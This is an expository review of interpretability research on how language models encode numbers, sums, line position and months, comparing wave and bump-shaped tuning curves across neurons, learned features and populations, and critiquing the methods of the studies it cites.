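The formula has no waves in a − b, the difference between the two numbers, which may be a gap. In the ReLU example, these waves were as large as the waves in a + b. Early neurons could write them into the residual stream, and later neurons could respond to them.

The list of periods may also be too short, since other work on number representations has found waves with periods of 20 and 50. As printed, the formula has no constant term. Unless the fitting code adds one, the formula can't give a neuron a nonzero average pre-activation without also giving it a slope.

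Some of the loss could occur even with the right formula. The fits minimise the squared error over all problems, but choosing between 63 and 73 depends on the small difference of 0.19 worked out above. An error that barely affects R² could change that choice, and thousands of neurons contribute errors.

Adding terms to the formula and repeating the replacement test would distinguish between some of these explanations. If adding waves in a − b recovered most of the lost performance, the general account would still hold but need a longer formula. If no reasonable set of waves did, the neurons would probably be doing something else as well.

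Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which they suspect uses additional methods because its MLPs are gated. A gated neuron multiplies two values, so it could form the products in the trigonometric identity directly. Their formula has a single pre-activation, so it would not describe such a neuron.

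### Waves or rules of thumb?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a long-standing split between researchers who think language models add with an algorithm and those who think they match patterns. The main work supporting pattern matching is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which argues that models use a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their patterns. The correct answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns, or fits them most strongly.

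In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each type of arithmetic problem. They listed the problems that activated each neuron most and compared them with the problems that fitted each heuristic. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they labeled the neuron with that heuristic. This gave 91% of the neurons at least one label.

The 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how many unimportant neurons would also get a label. Half of all results are even, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on parity would still overlap with "even result" by about 50%, which is not far below the threshold.

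Switching off neurons gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on problems that fitted the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The labels therefore help predict which problems a neuron matters for, even if they describe its response only roughly.

But a neuron whose response is a wave can also get one of these labels. For example, a neuron with the response cos(2π(a − 45)/100) has a single broad bump over the numbers 0 to 99, positive from 21 to 69 and strongest near 45. Under the overlap rule, it would count as a detector of first numbers in a range around 45. Likewise, a wave of period 2 would count as a detector of odd or even numbers.

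The two accounts differ more clearly for neurons that respond to a narrow band within a wide range of numbers, such as the one that responds to results between 150 and 180. A sum of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 repeats every 100, so it would predict the same response to results between 250 and 280. If the neuron doesn't respond there, that formula is wrong for it, and the straight-line terms couldn't fix the error. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. A fair comparison would fit both kinds of formula to the same neurons and score them on held-out numbers.

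Later work found that a neuron's heuristic labels can change with the format of the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. Llama-3-8B used many of the same neurons for all three. For addition, 54% of these shared neurons got exactly the same labels in every format, but for the other operations only 20 to 25% did. Most kept some labels in common, so a neuron near the 60% threshold may just have crossed it. A fitted curve would show how much the neuron's response had changed.

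*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between the two accounts. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8" into a question about months, which made the model answer February.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They averaged each neuron's activations over all prompts with the same sum to get its tuning curve for the sum. The neurons fell into separate groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none followed the 12-month cycle. Each neuron's output had the same period as its tuning curve. The neurons are specialised, as the heuristics account proposes, but they specialise in the periods described by the wave account.

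When Feucht and colleagues copied the state from a question about months into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The periods they recovered for addition were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114. But to change the model's answers by altering the waves directly, the researchers had to make them ten times as large as usual, which suggests that other signals also influence the answer.

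A good set of waves doesn't guarantee a general method of addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) describes a model whose internal representation of numbers improved with training, but whose accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in its training data. A formula that fits every neuron on two-digit sums may therefore fail on longer ones.

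## How are language model units tuned to numbers and to position in a line?

The periodic number codes in the last section came from models doing arithmetic. A simpler experiment puts a number in a plain sentence and measures how each neuron responds to the number's size. Wu and colleagues did this in their August 2026 audit of 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

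Each model was given the sentence "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40. The MLP neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with n was selected using some of the numbers, and its correlation was then computed on the rest. This was repeated with five random splits. The held-out correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the model.

Held-out scores are essential in a search this large. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If none of them were related to number and the search used 20 of the 40 numbers, the best neuron would still reach a correlation of about 0.85 on those 20 by chance. Its correlation on the other 20 would be around zero, give or take 0.23. Chance selection therefore can't explain the audit's results for numbers. The audit's neurons for concepts such as Paris did much worse, as their selectivity (d′) fell from about 6 to about 2, as described earlier.

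### Bumps that a linear search misses

All the neurons that Wu and colleagues found by linear correlation were monotonic, meaning that their activation only rose or only fell as the number grew. This follows from how correlation works. Its numerator is

Σ (n − 20.5) · f(n), summed over n from 1 to 40,

where f is the tuning curve and 20.5 is the average of the numbers. If f is a bump centred on 20.5, it has the same value at 20 and 21, at 19 and 22, and so on. The terms cancel in pairs and the correlation is exactly zero, however strongly the neuron responds. Moving the peak doesn't help much. A Gaussian bump with its peak at 18 and a width (standard deviation) of 8 has a correlation of only −0.29.

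Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second search with a parabola, an² + bn + c. They fitted it to the even or the odd numbers, scored it on the rest and kept the 30 neurons with the highest held-out R². They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the parabola's R² on all the data exceeded a straight line's by more than 0.15 and the parabola peaked between 5 and 36.

With this method, they found neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves in every model, hundreds to thousands among all the well-tuned neurons. The number in the top 30 varied by model family.

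| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0 and 23% | 0.51 and 0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the share. It rises with size in the Llama models, from 17% at one billion parameters to 43% at 70 billion, but falls from 23% in the smaller Gemma model to zero in the larger one.

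### What a parabola can and can't find

A parabola only roughly approximates a bump-shaped curve, and fitting one introduces another bias. The next table shows the results of applying the audit's rule to five hypothetical, noiseless neurons.

| Response to the numbers 1 to 40 | Correlation with n | R² of a line | R² of a parabola | Bell-shaped by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the logarithm of n | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.95 | No |
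| 0 for one-digit numbers, 1 for two-digit numbers | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Bump at 20.5 with a width of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Bump at 20.5 with a width of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Wave with a period of 10 | At most 0.20 | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 | No |

The narrow bump counts as bell-shaped, but with an R² of 0.39 it would have little chance of reaching the top 30. A neuron that responds only to numbers near 17 would be even harder to find. The wave would be missed entirely, although neurons with a period of 10 are important when models add. The top 30 therefore overrepresent broad, smooth curves, and the percentages don't show how common each shape is in the model.

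The second row is more worrying because the neuron only distinguishes one-digit from two-digit numbers, yet its correlation of 0.72 is within the range the audit reports for the best neurons. The parabola peaks at 28, where the true curve is flat, and the neuron counts as bell-shaped under the rule. A neuron that followed only the tens digit would have a correlation of 0.97.

Language models' internal states show an extra jump between 9 and 10. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the internal states of six models for the numbers 4 to 20. At every layer tested, a formula for the distance between two numbers fitted better if it added a fixed amount whenever one number had one digit and the other had two. There was no such jump at 15. Llama-3-8B had the jump at 10 even though its tokenizer turns both "9" and "10" into single tokens, so the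 number of tokens can't be the only cause.

The range from 1 to 40 contains this step and only nine numbers below it. A range from 10 to 99 would avoid the step, and fitting a curve with no fixed shape would distinguish a plateau from a peak. The audit also used only one sentence per number, so its curves don't average over contexts as a tuning curve should. A neuron that peaks at 18 in "The number is 18" may respond differently to "18 years old" or "page 18".

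The rule also looks only for peaks, so it misses dips, which are just as meaningful in these gated networks.

### Digits and words

To test whether neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves respond to quantity, Wu and colleagues correlated each neuron's curve for digits with its curve for spelled-out words. A neuron that responds only to the length of a digit string should show a weak correlation, because "10" is longer than "9" but "ten" is not longer than "nine".

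In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between a neuron's tuning curves for digits and for words was between 0.59 and 0.70, and 73 to 83% of the bell-shaped neurons had a correlation above 0.5. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B with a peak near 18 had almost identical curves, with a correlation of 0.96.

But randomly chosen neurons in these models had average correlations between 0.30 and 0.51. The margin above this baseline was large in the Phi models and modest in Ministral-8B. Some of the margin may come from selecting neurons with smooth digit curves, because these tend to have less scatter from one token to the next, which raises the correlation. Monotonic neurons with an equally good fit would be a fairer baseline. The correlation also ignores the height of the curves, so a neuron whose peak response is 4 for digits and 0.4 for words could score a perfect 1.

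The evidence for quantity is weakest in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-14B, the average correlation between the two curves was 0.01, or almost none. Tokenization alone doesn't explain this. Qwen's tokenizer splits "17" into "1" and "7", whereas Llama's keeps common two-digit numbers whole, but Phi-3.5-mini splits them too, and its bell-shaped neurons had an average correlation of 0.68. The lack of instruction training doesn't explain the difference alone either. The Qwen models in the audit were base models, while the Llama models had received instruction training, but Phi-4 was also a base model, and 27% of its top 30 neurons were bell-shaped.

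### A compressed scale

Wu and colleagues also derive the code for number that would be best if the model had to store each number n as a single quantity φ(n) between 0 and 1 and read it with a fixed amount of noise. Two neighbouring numbers are easy to tell apart where φ is steep. If n occurs with frequency p(n), errors on common numbers add more to the total error, so the best code makes the slope of φ proportional to p(n). In text, p(n) is roughly proportional to 1/n, so φ grows roughly as the logarithm of n. Over the range 1 to 40, the numbers 1 to 4 would take up almost half of the scale.

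This optimum is always monotonic, but it describes a summary of all the neurons. A population of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves can produce the same compressed scale if the curves are wider and further apart at larger numbers, so the derivation isn't evidence against bell-shaped tuning.

The distances between numbers inside the models follow a compressed scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, recorded the residual stream for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and averaged it over five sentences. In the better-fitting layers of Llama-3-8B, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in the distance between their vectors, while the plain difference explained 14 to 32%. The logarithm also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 10 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000.

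### Counting characters in a line

The clearest set of bump-shaped curves in a language model is for the number of characters so far in a line. Much of the text that models train on has a fixed line width, with a line break wherever the next word wouldn't fit. To predict the break, a model has to track this count, even though its input consists of tokens of varying length.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model inferred the width from the text itself and predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

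The units were learned features from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, with ten million features. In one prompt, the researchers noticed a feature that was active between about 35 and 55 characters into a line and another active between about 45 and 65. They then averaged every feature's activation at each character count and kept the ten features whose curves were smooth and varied most. Each curve has one bump. The bumps overlap, so two features are active at most character counts, and they widen as the count grows.

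The ten features were bound to have tidy curves because the researchers chose them for their smoothness. To check that the ten were enough, the researchers rebuilt the model's average state at each of 150 counts from these features alone, and the result was close to the original. Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar curves, including the widening.

One variable still doesn't describe all the features. A line with 120 characters must be at least 120 characters wide, so character count and line width are correlated. Suppose a feature responds only to lines at least 100 characters wide, and the sample has equally many lines of each width. Of the lines that reach 10 characters, 39% are that wide, and of those that reach 90, 85% are, so the feature would seem to be tuned to character count. Gurnee and colleagues drew separate curves for different widths and found some mixed selectivity.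 Of three features active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded at every width, one preferred wide lines and one responded mainly when the line was nearly full.

### How ten bumps cover one curve

A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the residual stream's values, predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 when applied after layer 1. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean an error of about five characters. The result is consistent with the model storing the count along one straight line, but does not establish it.

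Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors at each count and measured how many dimensions the 150 averages occupy. A straight line would need one, and a separate direction for every count would need about 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance. Within them, the averages form a single twisting curve rather than a straight line, roughly like a helix in the first three dimensions. The probe still succeeds because a curve can bend while advancing steadily in one direction, as a helix does along its axis.

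The learned features are related to this curve through their output directions. If feature i has the tuning curve f_i(s) and adds the direction d_i to the reconstruction, then the rebuilt state at count s is

x(s) = Σ f_i(s) · d_i.

Suppose two neighbouring features have directions at right angles, and the activation of one falls as cos θ while the other rises as sin θ. As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, x(s) moves along a quarter of a circle from d_1 to d_2. At the midpoint both activations are 0.71 and x(s) is still one unit long. The next pair continues the path from d_2 to d_3, so ten bumps divide one continuous curve into overlapping stretches. Researchers call such a curve a manifold and say that the features tile it.

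Because the curve bends, the model can separate many counts by the direction of their vectors, without using very long ones. On a straight line from the origin, 150 well-separated points would need vectors of very different lengths, and transformers remove most differences in length when they rescale the residual stream before each block.

Packing a long curve into a few dimensions has a side effect that matters for anyone fitting a formula. Suppose 150 points lie on a circle and the ideal arrangement would make each similar to its close neighbours and unrelated to all the others. The best approximation in five dimensions gives two points separated by an angle Δ a similarity of about

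(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

This curve is 1 at 0 degrees, falls to 0 at 72 and −0.25 at 108, then rises to 0.2 at 180. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same ripples, which they call ringing, in the model. They trained a separate probe for each character count, and each probe's average response fell away from its peak, then partly rose again further out. A Gaussian would not fit this second rise. The features' own curves don't have this rise, probably because their activation function sets weak responses to zero.

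### Moving the line break

The model uses the curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers erased the curve's top dimensions in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere.

They also changed the count directly. In their main example, the current line had 42 characters, the limit was about 50 and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten. The model correctly predicted a break. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another:

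new state = old state − μ(42) + μ(c).

They did this in three early layers at the last two tokens, and it changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this effect.

The model then compares the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each line break. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. One such head responds about equally with 5 and with 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together resolve the ambiguity, as a population of orientation-tuned cells does.

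These tuning curves also depend on the model counting from the right place. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", a string that marks sections in files listing code changes, into the example. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break then also attended to "@@", and the model stopped predicting the next line break. A tuning curve measured on ordinary prose would not have revealed this effect.

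### Are these place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells on a straight track. As with place cells, each feature responds in one stretch of the line, neighbouring stretches overlap, and the features together give a position that no single one could. Other features in the model respond at particular distances from the end of the line, much as boundary cells fire at particular distances from a wall. The widening of the features' tuning curves is more typical of how brains represent number, with broader curves for larger quantities.

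The researchers say that the analogy with place cells is imperfect, and that the largest difference is in the units. A place cell is a physical part of the brain, while a learned feature depends on the dictionary that researchers trained. A sparse dictionary can cover a bent curve only by giving different stretches to different features or by using several features everywhere, and the pressure for sparsity favours the first. The bumps are therefore partly a product of the method, though the curve in the residual stream is a fact about Claude. Dictionaries of different sizes agree, but this doesn't remove the doubt, because sparsity pushes all of them toward the same solution.

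In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the shapes of the regions covered by the features for days of the week depended on the kind of autoencoder.

The tiling was also much less neat than in the line-breaking study. Many partly redundant features covered each curve, and reconstructing it well took far more features than it had dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that identified the decade and others that responded to the last digit, with a peak every ten years. A single bump would not fit these last-digit features, which resemble grid cells more than place cells. Ten features for the last digit and ten for the decade can together distinguish 100 years, so this code needs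 far fewer features than one per year.

### Other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the line-breaking geometry in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B on four other tasks. The tasks involved the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the size of numbers in web text.

For brackets and table columns, one dimension accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the average states, and some bracket features in the Gemma models had tuning curves like those of place cells. But in Gemma-2-2B, the average states for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. Two clusters of points would also give a one-dimensional result, so this result doesn't show that the model represents the depths in order. A probe for bracket depth was at least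 99% accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57% accurate on new data.

Numbers gave Bassi and Tomar their worst result. None of the top 20 features in either Gemma model was monotonic at any layer tested, and they describe the curves as erratic. Wu and colleagues had found clear number tuning in Gemma-2-9B, one of the two models, but the studies hardly overlap. Bassi and Tomar sorted numbers by order of magnitude, so every number from 1 to 40 falls into one of their two lowest groups. They also measured learned features on varied web text, whereas Wu and colleagues measured neurons on one sentence. Some of Bassi and Tomar's averages probably rest on few examples, because very large numbers are rare in ordinary text. Measuring Wu and colleagues' neurons on the web text would show whether their clear tuning holds in other contexts.

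Singh (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B represents ordered words along straight lines in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*. Words for size and the digits 0 to 9 followed their order fairly well, but months had a correlation of only 0.41. A straight line is a poor test for months because December is next to January, just as it is a poor test for neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves. The directions for the three kinds of word were nearly at right angles, so the model doesn't seem to have one general scale for order.

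### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to the text itself. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. April is to June roughly as September is to November. Let C(d) be the strength of association between two months d apart, counted around the year. For simple word embeddings, which learn only from such pairs, the theory says that the main directions are patterns v satisfying

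Σ C(i − j) · v(j) = λ · v(i), summed over all months j.

Waves that fit a whole number of times into the year satisfy this equation. The cosine and sine with a period of 12 months usually have the largest λ, and together they make a circle. Waves with periods of 6 months, 4 months and so on add smaller ripples. If the association falls by a factor of e every 3 months, the 6-month wave has 0.58 times the amplitude of the 12-month wave. For years in history, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples, much like the curve for character counts. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model.

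The circle remained even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words, such as those for seasonal events, also depend on the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, whose embeddings form the circle of fifths.

This theory connects the two formulas that have come up most often, the wave and the bump. A neuron that reads from the circle of months has a pre-activation of the form

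z = A · cos(2π(m − m0)/12) + b,

where m is the month and m0 the preferred one. If m0 is July, b is −A/2 and the neuron has a ReLU, then z is positive only for June, July and August. The pre-activation is a wave over the whole year and the activation is a bump three months wide. A researcher who fitted one would report a periodic neuron, and a researcher who fitted the other would report something like a place cell.

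A circle in the representation doesn't mean that the model calculates with it. The last section described the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B used to add months, and none of them had a period of 12.

### Following the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that the similarity between two states reflects the shortest path between them along the curve, rather than the straight line between them. *Manifold steering* applies this distinction by changing a model's state step by step along a fitted curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving the state along the curve for weekdays shifted the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, because the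 line cuts across the inside of the curve. The same happened with months, letters and ages.

In the study of numbers up to 1,000, Cacioli pushed Llama's state along one straight direction for magnitude and measured how its comparisons of two quantities changed. The effect was four times as large as for random directions in layer 5, but only 1.2 times as large in layer 23, where the logarithmic scale was clearest. The model may not use the number scale in its later layers for comparisons. But if the scale is curved there, a straight push would soon move the state off it, and steps along the curve could give a different result.

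## Should the curve be fitted to a neuron, a learned feature or a whole population?

The last section described tuning curves for numbers in single neurons, tuning curves for line position in learned features, and a circle of months across a whole population. The choice of what to fit matters because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "display" and "visibility". Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

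### Two neurons and two variables

Suppose x and y vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and one neuron computes x + y while another computes x − y. The table shows the two neurons' values when x is 0.5.

| | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x − y | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half their sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For any fixed y, each neuron's curve for x is a straight line with a slope of 1, but changing y shifts the line up for one neuron and down for the other. Averaging over y gives both neurons the same curve, which explains half the variance in each neuron's responses. Half the sum of their responses equals x, so a curve fitted to that combination has an R² of 1.

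On a graph with one axis for each neuron, x lies along the direction (1, 1) and y along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the code is a rotated version of one that gives each variable its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. By its definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each of them. Here each neuron is polysemantic, since it responds to both variables, but the directions don't overlap, so the variables are not in superposition.

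A third feature would force an overlap, because a plane can hold only two directions at right angles. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart, and a decoder measures the activity along each direction and sets negative values to zero. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the decoder recovers all three strengths correctly. If the first two are both active with a strength of 1, it reads each as 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel and it reads each as 0.

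Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. "Red" and "transparent" seldom apply to the same word, so they rarely interfere when they share a neuron. Mixed selectivity usually involves variables that always have a value, such as an animal's position and heading. It is thought to be useful because nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout respond to combinations of variables, whereas superposition is useful because it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

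Papers often don't distinguish these terms. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes biological neurons as polysemantic and presents a method that splits a dopamine neuron's response into parts for value and salience. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) takes mixed selectivity as evidence that brains use superposition, although it notes that the conserved tuning of V1 and face cells is evidence against this. The x + y example shows why mixed responses alone are weak evidence of superposition. Polysemanticity also doesn't prove that a network has too few neurons for its features, since *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found it in networks with fewer features than neurons.

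A tuning experiment can also miss polysemanticity. If every text has the form "The number is n", a neuron that responds to both numbers and transparency will have a clean curve for numbers.

### The case for learned features

If a model's features lie along directions that no single neuron matches, a sparse dictionary might find those directions. For MLPs, researchers often use a transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features at a time. Each feature has an encoder direction that it reads from and a decoder direction that it writes to.

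Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give an example of where this helps. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One is neuron 5039, another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". None of them represents "red" alone. A transcoder trained on that layer had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder direction of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

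Learned features also do better than neurons on specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", on the same model. For each phrase, they picked the unit that best distinguished it from similar text, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the example that activated the unit most strongly. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. When the test could use several neurons, they still distinguished the phrases well, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. So a high classification score doesn't show that any one neuron is tuned to the phrase.

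The advantage depends on how the dictionary is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder's features matched 21.7% of phrases and another's matched 2.6%, although the two classified phrases about equally well.

### The evidence for neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and circuits of learned features were no smaller.

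Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than learned features partly because they used the MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. Circuits built from the coordinates of that output needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues also used a better method of estimating each unit's effect, which closed the remaining gap with learned features. But the main test covers only four sentence templates, and a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a simple tuning curve.

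Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how many learned features are really neurons. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. Such matches are too close to be due to chance, since in Gemma 3 4B the best of 20,480 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.08 with a given feature.

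They examined 13 public transcoders. In the one for Gemma 3 4B, two thirds of the way through the model, only 9% of features counted as neuron features at the 0.6 threshold, but they accounted for 64% of feature activations because they fired far more often than the others. At that depth, neuron features accounted for over half of activations in most of the transcoders. The result depends on the threshold and the layers chosen. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features accounted for between 14 and 59% of activations, and for more than half in only seven of the 13 transcoders.

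Neuron features also account for most of what the transcoder gets right about how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3 with all its features, about the same with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

The results on retraining are more mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In most configurations of their main training method, more than half the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. But with another common type of transcoder, about 67,000 features appeared in both, and only about 13,000 of them were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features had no matching neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. These features may be the best candidates for structure that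 only a dictionary can find.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on arithmetic also leave open that features that don't match neurons may matter more than they suggest. They looked for transcoder features that write to the same 16-dimensional subspace as the 28 addition neurons found by Feucht and colleagues. One transcoder had 87 such features, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing all 87 reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the other 24 to be artifacts, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But accuracy fell much further when they were removed along with the 63, which suggests that they carry a redundant part of the signal that matters once the others are gone.

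### Strong and weak activations

A neuron's strongest activations can be coherent even if its weaker ones aren't. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model judge ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts were each unit's strongest examples, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

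The first result needs a control that runs the same test on random directions, to show how much of the neurons' score is specific to neurons. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of trained neurons.

The second result matters more for curve fitting, because a tuning curve averages over weak activations as well as strong ones. One remedy is to fit the curve to only the strongest activations, but it then describes only part of the neuron's activity.

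### Line position in single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski used such a filter to test whether neurons in Gemma 3 4B have tuning curves like those of the line-position features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at 11 widths, from 30 to 80 characters, which gave 14,455 samples. At each token, they kept the 32 strongest of a layer's 10,240 neurons and set the rest to zero. They then averaged each neuron's remaining activation at every character position. They also recorded how often each transcoder feature was active at each position.

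They kept curves that met three conditions:

- The peak lay between 10 and 70 characters.
- The peak stood out from the rest of the curve by at least 0.4.
- The width at half the peak's height was between 8 and 35 characters.

They matched features with neurons by comparing the directions of their weights, then computed the rank correlation between each pair's tuning curves. Matching by weights first is a good choice because a matched pair can still have different tuning curves.

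Of the eight cleanest features in layer 20, seven had a neuron whose curve peaked in the same place and had a similar width. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.98, and one pair had similar curves but dissimilar weights. The eighth feature had a broad peak, and 462 neurons had curves that correlated with it above 0.7. None of them had matching weights, so a high correlation between curves can be weak evidence that a neuron matches a feature.

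The agreement was much weaker across the whole model. Only 27 of the 142 features the filter accepted in 34 layers (19%) were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the filter too loose, because it accepts any single bump, however blunt. That may explain some of the difference, but choosing the eight cleanest features may also have favoured those that match neurons.

The curves also average over line widths, so a preference for wide lines could again look like tuning to late positions. This error would affect the curves of both a neuron and its matching feature, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

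Still, the experiment eases the doubt that the dictionary's sparsity might have produced the bumps in the line-breaking study, because the matching neurons belong to Gemma itself. However, keeping only the strongest 32 also favours narrow curves. It is less clear how much Gemma relies on these neurons. Removing them only slightly reduced its accuracy at predicting line breaks, and information about line position affected its predictions more in the first few layers, long before these neurons.

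### One neuron, four curves

Neuron 4858 in layer 20 matched one line-position feature through its positive activations and another through its negative ones. A single curve fitted to its average activation would mix the two.

This is possible because a gated neuron's activation is the product of Swish(x_gate) and x_in. The activation is positive when the gate value x_gate and the linear value x_in are both positive or both negative. A gate value of 3 and a linear value of 1 give an activation of about 2.9. A gate value of −1 and a linear value of −10.6 also give about 2.9, because Swish turns −1 into about −0.27. The contexts that produce these two activations may have nothing in common.

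*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron of this kind in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output direction makes the word "again" more likely. When its gate and linear value were both positive, its largest activations had no clear pattern. When both were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the largest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". In another 68% of cases, the gate was positive and the linear value negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely. The strongest of these activations came before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" and "instead".

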